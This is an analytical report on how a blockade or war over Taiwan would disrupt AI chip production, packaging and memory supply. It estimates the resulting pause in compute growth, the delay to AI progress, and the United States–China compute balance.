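Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity for the 3 to 5 nanometre processes used to make current AI processors (smaller numbers mean newer processes). TSMC also does most of the packaging, with a technique called CoWoS that places processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. All of its CoWoS capacity is in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess*.

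Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of very fast chips that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea. The third supplier, the American company Micron, makes it in Taiwan and Japan, and none is made in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 memory accounted for 63 per cent of the four largest AI chip designers' spending on components. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes all three suppliers as effectively sold out and forecasts that the shortage will last through 2027.

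A war confined to Taiwan would probably end the memory shortage, because the packaging lines that use the memory would stop. SK Hynix and Samsung could then stockpile HBM until someone could package it. But if the war spread to Korea, a packaging plant in Arizona would have very little memory to use.

### Arizona's wafers go back to Taiwan

TSMC's first Arizona fab has been making chips in volume since late 2024 and now produces processors for Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators. TSMC sends all of these processors to Taiwan for packaging, and a blockade would stop those shipments.

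Several companies are building packaging plants in the United States. Amkor, an American packaging company, expects to start production in Arizona in early 2028, and TSMC signed a ten-year agreement in June 2026 to buy packaging from it. The market-research firm TrendForce reports that Amkor's chief executive expects the partnership to give customers a supply chain entirely within the United States. TSMC also plans its own packaging plant in Arizona and was still seeking permits for it in January 2026, according to TrendForce.

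The table gives the main dates. The fab dates come from The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026), IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026), Evertiq's *TSMC breaks ground on third Arizona fab* (2025) and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). The packaging plant dates come from Tom's Hardware.

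| Plant | What it makes | Start | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC Arizona, first fab | 4 nm processors | Announced 2020 | Since late 2024 |
| TSMC Arizona, second fab | 3 nm processors | Equipment arrives from late 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 |
| TSMC Arizona, third fab | More advanced processors | Ground broken April 2025 | Equipment arrives September 2027 |
| Amkor, Arizona | Packaging | Ground broken October 2025 | Early 2028 |
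| SK Hynix, Indiana | Packaged memory | Initial work April 2026 | Second half of 2028 |
| TSMC Arizona, packaging | CoWoS | Planned | Before 2029 |

Until 2028, Intel is the main alternative. It packages its own chips in New Mexico and has begun to attract outside customers. Google has reportedly booked it to package more than three million TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in 2028.

### Could other fabs make the processors?

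Processors would be easier to replace than packaging, because AI uses only a small part of the world's supply of advanced processors. In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only about 12 per cent of advanced processor production. Epoch AI estimates that production at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, the silicon discs that manufacturers cut into chips, so the four companies used about 400,000.

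Foundries other than TSMC had about a tenth of the capacity, or roughly 330,000 wafers a year. That was enough to meet most of AI companies' 2025 needs if they outbid the makers of phones and laptops. But Samsung and Intel could not make the same processors without a redesign, and Stratechery's essay *TSMC Risk* says it takes years to get a chip working on a new process.

Intel's newest Arizona fab shows why usable supply can be smaller than capacity. Intel says the fab can start more than 10,000 wafers a week, or over 500,000 a year, which is more than the four designers used in 2025. But its yields will probably not reach the industry standard until early 2027, and Intel needs the fab for its own processors.

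Using TSMC's Arizona fab avoids the redesign, since it already makes Blackwell processors. TSMC says only that the campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. At 20,000 a month, it could make 240,000 a year, or 60 per cent of what the four designers used in 2025. That share will be lower by 2027, because AI companies need more wafers every year.

### When would the stock stop growing?

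Whether the compute stock grows during a war depends on how many chips retire as well as how many arrive. Let K be the stock, which grows at a rate g while a fraction d of it retires each year. Chipmakers then have to supply (g + d)K a year, with gK adding to the stock and dK replacing what retires. If only a share s of that output survives the start of a war, then

yearly change in the stock = s(g + d)K − dK

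The stock stops growing when this is zero, which happens when the surviving share falls to

s = d / (g + d)

Growth is continuous here, so g is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI's older estimate of 3.3-fold growth a year gives g = 1.19. If chips last five years on average, d is 0.2, and the stock stops growing if the surviving share is 14 per cent.

Growth has slowed since then. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year, which gives g = 0.96 and a threshold of 17 per cent. Epoch AI also finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so the two measures roughly agree. Slower growth raises the threshold because a year's output is then smaller relative to the chips that need replacing.

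How long chips last matters more than which of these growth rates is used, and it is also less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* says that AI hardware generally lasts several years but that the exact lifespan is controversial, and its estimates of the total stock don't subtract chips that have been retired.

The formula also assumes that the same fraction of chips retires every year, whatever their age, but most AI chips are still new. Epoch AI measures their computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors with the same capacity. Its estimates of sales in 2022 and 2023 add up to about 1.6 million H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. If every chip sold in 2022 and 2023 had failed at the end of 2025, the world would have lost only about 8 per cent of its AI compute.

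Suppose instead that every chip lasts exactly L years. The chips retiring when the war begins were sold L years earlier, when output was e^(−gL) of its level at the start of the war. If output grows 2.6-fold a year and chips last five years, that is less than 1 per cent, so almost any surviving production would keep the stock growing at first. Retirements would then rise quickly as the much larger shipments of later years reached the same age.

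The table shows the surviving share of pre-war output at which the stock stops growing. The last two columns assume 2.6-fold growth before the war.

| Chip life | Steady retirement, 3.3-fold growth | Steady retirement, 2.6-fold growth | Exact life, when war begins | Exact life, three years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 22% | 26% | 6% | 100% |
| 5 years | 14% | 17% | 1% | 15% |
| 8 years | 10% | 12% | Under 0.1% | 1% |

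If production stopped completely and chips lasted five years on average, 82 per cent of the stock would remain after one year and 67 per cent after two, if the same share of chips retired each year. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 99 per cent would remain after one year and 95 per cent after two, but only 62 per cent after four. The second pattern is probably more realistic for the first few years, because companies that could not buy replacements would keep old chips running for longer. Some chips would still fail early, and spare parts would become harder to get.

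The compute available to developers would also keep growing for a few months after deliveries stopped, because companies would still be installing chips that had already been sold. Epoch AI estimates that of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. Installing the rest would delay the start of a pause by three to six months. Some of these chips could still be with server makers, though, and a blockade would trap any that were in Taiwan.

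### A three-month blockade

The effect of a short blockade depends mainly on whether the fabs keep running. If they do, finished chips pile up in Taiwan and ship when the blockade ends. They arrive up to three months late, but almost no production is lost. Developers might hardly notice, since they would still be installing chips from before the blockade.

Restarting a fab takes longer if the electricity fails, and past accidents give some idea of how much longer. After a magnitude-7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien in April 2024, TSMC said that more than 70 per cent of its fab equipment was working again within ten hours. Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, took about six weeks to return to nearly normal production after a winter storm cut off its power in February 2021.

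A long power cut can also ruin unfinished chips. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and package it about eight weeks before. If production had to start again with new wafers, finished accelerators would take at least four months. A three-month blockade, six weeks of repairs and four months of production would add up to a gap of eight or nine months.

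Because of the installation backlog, the pause in operating compute would be shorter, between zero and about six months. But no one has ever restarted all of Taiwan's leading fabs at once. They would all need the same engineers and spare parts at the same time, whereas the Austin fab could call on suppliers whose other customers were mostly working normally.

### A year without enough fuel

A year-long blockade would far outlast Taiwan's normal stocks of coal and natural gas, although the government could power the fabs for longer by cutting electricity to other users. Even with power, the fabs would run short of imported gases, chemicals and spare parts.

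The 2026 war in Iran raised similar worries about energy and helium, but its effect on TSMC seems to have been small. TSMC (2026) reported that its revenue rose 12 per cent from the first quarter to the second and its gross margin rose to 67.7 per cent. These figures fit Epoch AI's forecast for that war, but they are weak evidence of what a blockade of Taiwan itself would do.

There is no close precedent for restarting a group of advanced fabs after a year without production. A low estimate comes from a March 2021 fire at a fab owned by the Japanese chipmaker Renesas. The fire damaged part of one clean room, and the company needed about three months to restore full production. A higher estimate comes from TSMC's second Arizona fab, where equipment begins to arrive in late 2026 and mass production should follow in the third quarter of 2027. Installing and testing the equipment should therefore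 take nine months to a year. An idle fab in Taiwan would already have its equipment, and its engineers if they had stayed.

If fabs took three to twelve months to restart and another four to make the first accelerators, new chips would arrive 19 to 28 months after the blockade began. Any chips stranded in Taiwan could leave as soon as the ports and airports reopened. The 19-month figure requires an orderly end to the blockade and suppliers able to serve every fab at once. If fighting damaged the power grid, new chips could take longer than 28 months, even from undamaged fabs.

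### If Taiwan lost its fabs and engineers

Losing the fabs would force the industry to rebuild elsewhere. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, says a new fab takes two to three years to build. In comments quoted by Stratechery, he said TSMC's spending in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little to 2027's. He expected the main increase in 2028 and 2029.

TSMC's record in Arizona suggests that an experienced company with a site ready can realistically bring a fab into production in three years, and that a first attempt takes longer. The third fab there will receive its first equipment 29 months after groundbreaking. If it then follows the second fab's schedule, volume production will begin a little over three years after groundbreaking. The first fab took about four and a half years from announcement to production. Fortune's *TSMC's Arizona chip production yields surpass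 Taiwan in win for U.S. push* (2024) attributes part of the delay to a shortage of workers able to install advanced equipment.

Rebuilding only what AI needs would be a smaller job. Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, which implies that companies sold about 13 million H100 equivalents that year. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, they will reach an annual rate of about 53 million at the start of 2027. The roughly 400,000 wafers used in 2025 yielded about 33 H100 equivalents each. At that yield, the 2027 rate would require about 1.6 million wafers a year, or somewhat fewer because newer designs get more computing power from each wafer.

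If a fab makes 25,000 wafers a month, five or six fabs would be enough. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* (2026) puts the cost of a leading-edge fab at $25 billion to $35 billion, so six would cost at most about $210 billion. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. AI companies could afford the fabs, but ASML would have to supply lithography machines for them all at once, and someone would have to train the staff.

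Building new fabs would take three to four and a half years, and raising yields and volume would take about another year, so output would return to its pre-war level in about four to six years. This estimate is a judgement, since no country has ever had to replace an industry of this kind quickly. Governments could speed up permits and redirect equipment from other fabs, but a shortage of trained engineers could slow every site at once.

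The pause itself could end much earlier, because some of the plants in the table would open during the war. Suppose the war began at the start of 2027. Arizona's 20,000 wafers a month would yield about 8 million H100 equivalents a year, or 15 per cent of pre-war output. Intel's packaging could handle a similar amount by 2028. Three million of Google's TPUs would provide about 7.5 million H100 equivalents, based on the average of about 2.5 each in the third quarter of 2026 in Epoch AI's figures for shipments by Broadcom, which supplies them.

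The two constraints would therefore allow a surviving share of about 15 per cent from 2028, provided Intel could package Arizona's processors instead of the TPUs it had planned for. That is close to the 17 per cent threshold that applies if chips retire steadily. If every chip lasts exactly five years, 15 per cent is above the threshold for roughly the first two years. The stock could start growing again in 2028, after a pause of perhaps a year.

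But growth could still be far below normal after a pause in this strict sense ended. With a surviving share of 15 per cent and few retirements, the stock would grow by little more than 10 per cent in a year, whereas in peacetime it would have more than doubled. A forecaster who assumed normal growth as soon as the pause ended would badly underestimate the shortage.

### Do 20 months and 15 years fit the evidence?

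The 20-month estimate from the earlier forum discussion was of how long rivals would take to catch up with TSMC. Intel's experience makes that plausible for a company that already has a new process and a working fab. Its Arizona fab became fully operational in October 2025 and should reach industry-standard yields in early 2027, about 15 to 18 months later. That period covers only improving production at an existing fab, and Intel had already spent years developing the process.

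Twenty months is too little time to replace TSMC's volume. The third Arizona fab will not have received its first equipment 20 months after groundbreaking, and Amkor's packaging plant needs more than two years to reach production. The estimate is near the low end of the 19 to 28 months calculated above for a year-long blockade. A forecaster could reasonably use it for that case if the fabs and their staff survive, although the original claim was about something different.

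Schneider and Prasad's figure of fifteen years for the wider chip industry looks much too long for AI chips. TSMC took less than a third of that time to get its first Arizona fab from announcement to volume production, even with labour problems. Even replacing all of TSMC's 2025 advanced capacity, about 3 million wafers a year, would take about ten fabs of the size assumed here and cost $250 billion to $350 billion. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) puts TSMC's planned investment in the United States alone at $265 billion.

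Breckenfeld's warning that the industry could fall "a decade behind" was mainly about lost know-how, which money can't quickly replace. Some of that know-how is now in Arizona, where TSMC employs more than 3,500 people. According to Fortune, early yields at the first fab were higher than TSMC's in Taiwan. This shows TSMC can transfer its methods to another country, though its Arizona staff could get help from Taiwan whenever they needed it.

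If the Arizona staff could keep the existing processes running on their own, the industry would retain 4 nanometre production, and 3 nanometre production once the second fab was working. Those processes are good enough for current AI accelerators. Losing TSMC's researchers might instead slow the improvement from one chip to the next, and this could continue for years after the number of chips had recovered.

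The 2021 chip shortage suggests another reason recovery could be slow. According to Stratechery, TSMC raised its investment sharply in 2021, then kept it roughly flat and reduced it in 2023 and 2024, which contributed to today's shortage of AI chips. Companies are reluctant to build fabs that may stand idle once a shortage ends. After a war, they might worry that Taiwan's fabs would reopen and leave them with too much capacity. That worry would be strongest after a blockade and much weaker if the fabs had been destroyed.

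A 15-year shortage of AI chips would probably require a wider war that also cut off Korean memory, Japanese materials or the supply of lithography machines. TSMC's construction record in Arizona is of little use for predicting that case, because all its foreign suppliers were working normally while it built there.

### Why the year of the war matters

If current plans go ahead, a war in the 2030s would remove a smaller share of AI chip production than a war in 2027. The City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona* says about 30 per cent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and below will be in Arizona once all the announced fabs are complete. AI companies might get more than 30 per cent of their usual supply from those fabs, since they could outbid phone makers for the wafers. In 2025, 30 per cent of advanced capacity would have been more than twice what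 AI companies needed.

But TSMC has given no completion date and says the pace will depend on demand. By the time the fabs are ready, AI may also need much more than 30 per cent of advanced capacity. Epoch AI expects that share to grow as Nvidia moves to 3 nanometre processors.

Packaging may stay in Taiwan for longer. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) describes how TSMC is turning Taibao, a city in Chiayi county, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity rose from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025. If TSMC keeps expanding packaging in Taiwan as fast as Amkor and Intel expand it in America, the share of output at risk will hardly fall.

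A later war would leave a larger surviving stock of AI chips. If the world's AI computing power grows 2.6-fold a year, there will be about 18 times as much at the start of 2030 as at the start of 2027. Even if a war in 2030 stopped all chip production, developers would have far more computing power than after a war in 2027, at least until the chips wore out.

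## How far would a shortage of computing power delay AI?

If the compute available to leading developers stopped growing for three years, advanced AI might be delayed by less than three years, because researchers would keep finding methods that get more out of the same chips. The length of the delay depends on how much of AI's progress comes from better methods, and on whether methods can keep improving without growth in compute.

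### From a pause to a delay

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, close to Epoch AI's range of four- to fivefold. Fourfold growth adds 0.6 factors of ten to effective compute each year. If methods also become about three times as efficient each year, they add another 0.5, for a total of 1.1 factors of ten, or nearly thirteenfold growth.

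Let c be the yearly contribution of compute and a the yearly contribution of algorithms, both in factors of ten. During a pause of L years, compute adds nothing and algorithmic progress runs at a fraction f of its old rate. Effective compute then grows by L × f × a instead of L × (c + a). Once growth returns to its old rate, developers need an extra year for every c + a they have missed, so:

delay = L × (1 − f·a / (c + a))

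With c = 0.6, a = 0.5 and a three-year pause, the delay is 1.6 years if algorithmic progress continues at full speed (f = 1), 2.3 years if it runs at half speed, and three years if it stops. The formula and the delays are this reference's own arithmetic. None of the studies below estimates the effect of a war.

The formula applies only if developers reach the milestone after the pause ends. If the milestone is one year away when the war begins, developers need another 1.1 factors of ten. At f = 1, better methods alone would provide these in 2.2 years. Developers would then reach the milestone during the pause, 1.2 years late instead of the 1.6 years the formula gives.

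### How fast do methods improve?

Nobody outside the AI companies can observe algorithmic progress directly. Researchers usually estimate how much extra compute should have improved AI performance, and attribute the rest of the improvement to better methods. An error in the estimate for compute therefore carries over into the estimate for algorithmic progress.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists several estimates of algorithmic progress. The lowest widely cited estimate, from Ho and colleagues (2024), is threefold a year for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. The highest, from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, is tenfold a year for the whole development process. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate was about fourfold a year, according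 to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026).

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use METR's time horizon to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year, with a 95 per cent interval of about twofold to 37-fold. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reconstruct a slower rate of 2.1-fold a year for 2012 to 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of about ninefold a year for models with the best algorithms of their time, with a range of three- to fortyfold.

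*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the outlying estimate of sixtyfold a year. This is the rate at which the compute needed to match an earlier model's capability falls. Developers who are catching up can learn from the leader, who has nobody to learn from, so the rate is a poor guide to what leading developers could achieve during a pause.

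The table applies each estimate to a three-year pause, with c fixed at 0.6.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | a | Delay at f = 1 | Delay at f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 2.0 years | 2.5 years |
| Ho and colleagues, in Cunningham and colleagues | 3-fold | 0.48 | 1.7 years | 2.3 years |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 0.54 | 1.6 years | 2.3 years |
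| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 9-fold | 0.95 | 1.2 years | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI | 10-fold | 1.00 | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |
| MIRI (catching up only) | 60-fold | 1.76 | 0.8 years | 1.9 years |

If algorithmic progress continues at full speed, using Epoch AI's estimate instead of the lowest one shortens the delay by almost a year. At half speed the difference is about five months, and if progress stops there is no difference. How fast algorithmic progress continues therefore matters more to a forecast than which estimate it uses.

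### Does research need more chips?

Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model that the time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute researchers have for experiments. They also assume that each discovery makes the next one harder, so progress can keep its pace only if the compute for experiments keeps growing. This is why growth in the time horizon is proportional to growth in compute in their model.

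They tested one part of this by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family use nearly the same methods, so differences between them should mostly reflect compute. If the theory is right, a given percentage increase in compute should lengthen the time horizon by a fixed percentage. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation across 30 data points, and 95 per cent after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its compute. The gains seemed to level off slightly for the largest models, and the researchers do not consider the test decisive. The test also did not examine whether research needs compute, which remains an assumption.

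Under OpenAI's own projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks with 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, the delay for month-long tasks is seven years. If the levelling off is real, delays are longer, and week-long tasks at 50 per cent reliability arrive seven years late instead of two.

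These delays are long because the slowdown never ends, which delays each milestone more than the one before. After a war, chip production would presumably recover. If it returned to its old rate of growth, no milestone could be delayed by more than the length of the pause.

The equation behind the model can also show what would happen in a pause. Suppose that doubling the inputs to research (staff, experiments and so on) doubles the speed at which efficiency rises, and that inputs growing threefold a year produce threefold progress, which is about the balance that Cunningham and colleagues assume. If those inputs stop growing, efficiency rises by the same absolute amount each year instead of the same percentage. After t years, algorithmic progress has fallen to this fraction of its old rate:

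f(t) = 1 / (1 + 2.3·a·t)

The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of ten. With a = 0.5, progress runs at 46 per cent of its old rate after one year, 30 per cent after two and 22 per cent after three. It averages 43 per cent over the three years, and a milestone that developers reach just as the pause ends is 2.4 years late.

Milestones further off would be delayed more, because researchers would have used up the easier discoveries during the pause and their progress would take time to return to its old rate once new chips arrived. On the same assumptions, a milestone reached one year after the pause would be 2.7 years late, and the delay for distant milestones would approach the full three years. The simple formula leaves out this extra delay because it assumes that algorithmic progress recovers at once.

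A chip shortage would not stop companies from hiring, however. In a variant of Whitfill and colleagues' model, algorithmic progress depends on staff as well as compute, and staff numbers keep growing at OpenAI's rate of 1.6-fold a year. Halving compute growth then cuts growth in the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. By the same calculation, stopping compute growth altogether would cut it by about 90 per cent, and a three-year pause in compute growth would cause a delay of about 2.7 years.

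### Could more researchers replace missing chips?

That variant assumes a fixed value for how well staff can substitute for compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using figures they collected on staff, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by using far more compute per researcher, the two must be fairly good substitutes.

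The elasticity of substitution measures how easily companies can replace compute with researchers, or researchers with compute. It is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when labour becomes 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute. A value above one means companies can readily make the swap, while a value near zero means they need both in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Whitfill and Wu's first model gives 2.58, so extra researchers could make up for much of the missing compute. Their second gives −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It assumes that useful experiments must be close in size to the largest current models, and so become more expensive as AI models grow.

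The data cannot show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third as large as training compute. The results don't depend on the size of that fraction, but they would change if it varied over the years, especially in the second model. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90 per cent of research and development compute going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs.

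Even if the second model is right, algorithmic progress could continue during a pause. The number of near-frontier experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute for one frontier model. Neither would grow during a pause, so the company could run as many experiments as before, though it couldn't speed up its research by hiring.

METR's researchers predicted in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that limits on compute would slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat", and that more investment in algorithms would partly offset the slowdown. Such an offset would be hard to achieve if staff and experiments had to grow together.

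### Methods that pay off only at scale

A shortage could also reduce the value of the discoveries researchers do make, because some methods help large models much more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small language models with and without particular improvements. Most cut the compute needed by less than half. Together, the improvements made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their individual gains.

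Gundlach and colleagues then compared the LSTM, a standard design for language models before 2017, with the transformer, which has since replaced it, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² operations, the training compute that the trend among notable models gives for 2023, though the very largest models used much more. At that scale, they estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to early transformers. They attributed another 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and the amount of training text, which also matters more at scale. Measured in factors of ten, these two changes make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold progress they reconstruct for 2012 to 2023.

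During a pause, a developer that already has a huge stock of chips could still switch to a better design and get the gain that design offers at the developer's current scale, so it does not follow that a pause would stop 88 per cent of algorithmic progress. The developer would lose the further gain from making the model larger.

Past progress gives a rough idea of how much algorithms would improve without more compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, for a model trained with only 10¹⁶ operations, the same decade of discoveries might have brought a twentyfold gain rather than a 3,360-fold one. Measured in factors of ten, that is 1.3 against 3.5, so a developer whose compute had never grown would have seen about 37 per cent as much algorithmic progress. If algorithms kept improving at 37 per cent of their usual rate (f = 0.37), a three-year pause in compute growth would delay the milestone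 by 2.5 years.

The 37 per cent figure could be too high, because it assumes researchers would have made the same discoveries without more compute. Without it, they might never run a large experiment on a method that looks unimpressive in small ones. The figure could also be too low. Cunningham and colleagues suggest researchers found methods suited to large models because they expected to have more compute each year. If they knew no more was coming, they might look for ways to get more from small training runs, as university laboratories already do.

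Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. If developers were already at that limit when the war began, AI would stop improving until new chips arrived, even if researchers found better algorithms, and the delay would be as long as that pause.

The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 rest on a long extrapolation. The study also leaves out reasoning models and most improvements in training data. Better data might be easier to produce in a shortage than a new design that needs large experiments, and that would raise f.

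To keep up its old pace for three years, the field would have to make its methods about 32 times as efficient. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* cites a remark by Amodei that AI companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes twofold and occasionally tenfold. Reaching 32-fold would take 19 of the 1.2-fold improvements or five of the twofold ones, and probably more, since gains tend to overlap.

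This evidence suggests that f = 1 is optimistic and a complete halt is unlikely. For a three-year pause, values between about 0.3 and 0.6 seem reasonable. They would mean a delay of roughly 2.2 to 2.6 years if algorithmic progress recovered promptly. In a shorter pause, research would have less time to slow down. For a one-year pause, the straight-line model gives an average f of about 0.67 and a delay of about eight months.

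### Moving the chips that remain

Developers could also shorten the delay by concentrating their existing chips on their most advanced model. Multiplying that model's compute by m adds log₁₀ m factors of ten, which shortens the delay by log₁₀ m / (c + a) years. Doubling the compute by moving chips from serving customers to training would save about three months. In the simulation discussed earlier, merging American laboratories increases compute 2.5-fold, which would save about four months. A company gets this benefit only once, and loses it if it moves the chips back before reaching the milestone.

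Companies may have a larger reserve in the computing power they already use for research. If final training runs still take only a tenth of research compute, as the estimate for OpenAI in 2024 suggests, a company could make one run ten times as large without new chips. That would save up to 11 months. Experiments would have to stop during the run, so it would make sense to do them first. Companies could do the same in peacetime, but they have less reason to when next year's chips will make the larger run possible anyway.

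Taking chips from customers also means giving up revenue. A laboratory could instead rent or buy chips from other firms. Epoch AI's work on chip sales, cited earlier, found that frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. A rich laboratory might therefore keep adding compute for some time after the world's stock stopped growing, pausing only when it could buy or rent no more.

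### What happens when chips return

The formula assumes that compute growth returns to its old rate of fourfold a year as soon as the pause ends. Suppose a three-year pause begins when the milestone is five years away, and algorithmic progress continues at full speed. The formula then gives a delay of 1.6 years. If compute instead grows 6.3-fold a year after the pause, the delay falls to 1.1 years, and if it grows only twofold, the delay rises to three years.

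Slow growth is the more likely of the two if Taiwan loses its fabs. In the case worked out earlier, the pause lasted perhaps a year, and then the stock of compute grew by only about 10 per cent a year. If that slow growth continued for three years before normal growth returned, developers would miss about 2.3 orders of magnitude of compute. A milestone beyond that period would be about two years late if f = 1 throughout, or about three years late if f = 0.5. A forecaster who counted only the one-year pause would expect a delay of six to nine months.

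Growth could briefly be faster than normal after a blockade that left the fabs intact. Memory makers might have stockpiled chips for packaging, and developers would have a backlog of methods to try at larger scale.

### AI researchers on a fixed stock

All these estimates would be too pessimistic if AI systems could do enough of the research themselves. They already do a good deal of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, people working on OpenAI's coding tool Codex merged very-high-effort code on about 2 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2025, and on about 8 per cent a year later. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as reporting in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI to write code had grown 100-fold in six months. In a shortage, using chips this way would leave fewer for experiments.

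Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, but each discovery makes the next one harder, so this feedback may not sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in chips or staff if each extra point on the index made research at least 15 per cent more productive.

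They estimate that the actual figure is about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still unclear. Anthropic's staff later reported that a more recent model made them about four times as productive, which works out at a compounded gain of 9 per cent for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely too high. On this evidence, the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, although it seems to be getting stronger.

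Feedback below the threshold can still shorten the delay from a pause. In the straight-line model above, with nothing else growing, feedback exactly at the threshold would keep algorithmic progress at its old rate (f = 1). Feedback as strong as Cunningham and colleagues estimate would raise the three-year average from 0.43 to about 0.61. A milestone that developers reach as the pause ends would then be 2.2 years late instead of 2.4, so AI researchers at their 2026 level would shorten the delay by about three months.

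Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is more open to a self-sustaining acceleration. Tadepalli holds both chips and human staff fixed, which is close to the situation in a pause, and sets two conditions for such an acceleration. AI has to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough, and it has to become efficient enough that the same chips can run more and more AI researchers. Each condition holds if a ratio is above one. The central estimates are 3.45 for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the second is barely met.

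When Tadepalli varied the inputs across the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. The conditions also describe the long-run trend of progress, and a pause might end well before any acceleration became noticeable. More important for a chip shortage, the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. If Whitfill and Wu's second model is right, a growing population of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips to test their ideas.

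A test by METR also suggests that AI agents doing research may run out of easy improvements. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents trying to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model, found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending. Returns to human work held up better, with each 1 per cent gain in speed costing roughly $2,500. The agents' results come from a single run, and newer systems may do better.

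If AI researchers eventually become much more productive, faster algorithmic progress could make up for the missing compute, but it would have to run at 2.2 times its old rate throughout the pause. The milestone would then arrive when the old trend predicted, but later than it would have without the war, when developers would have had the same AI researchers and more chips. If AI doubled the rate of algorithmic progress with or without the war, a three-year pause would delay the milestone by 1.1 years.

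The delay may also differ between milestones. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI research to speed up first on tasks whose results a computer can easily check, such as writing software or making an algorithm faster. Progress on other abilities may depend more on new data or on ideas that are harder to test. With a fixed stock of chips, AI researchers might therefore build an automated coder almost on schedule but reach AGI years late.

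## Would the United States or China have more computing power afterwards?

The United States would probably keep several times as much AI computing power as China for years after a war that stopped Taiwan's fabs. It would lose many more new chips than China would, but it already has most of the world's AI chips, and China makes too few to catch up quickly. That could change if China captured fabs that still worked, or if a peace settlement gave it access to Taiwan's chips.

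### Why the split affects the date

The split affects a timeline because either country could reach the milestone first. If Chinese developers are nine months behind American ones when a war starts, and the war delays the Americans by two years but not the Chinese, China reaches the milestone first, only nine months later than the Americans would have without a war. The 2025 simulation, which cut only the American company's supply, allowed little delay for the same reason.

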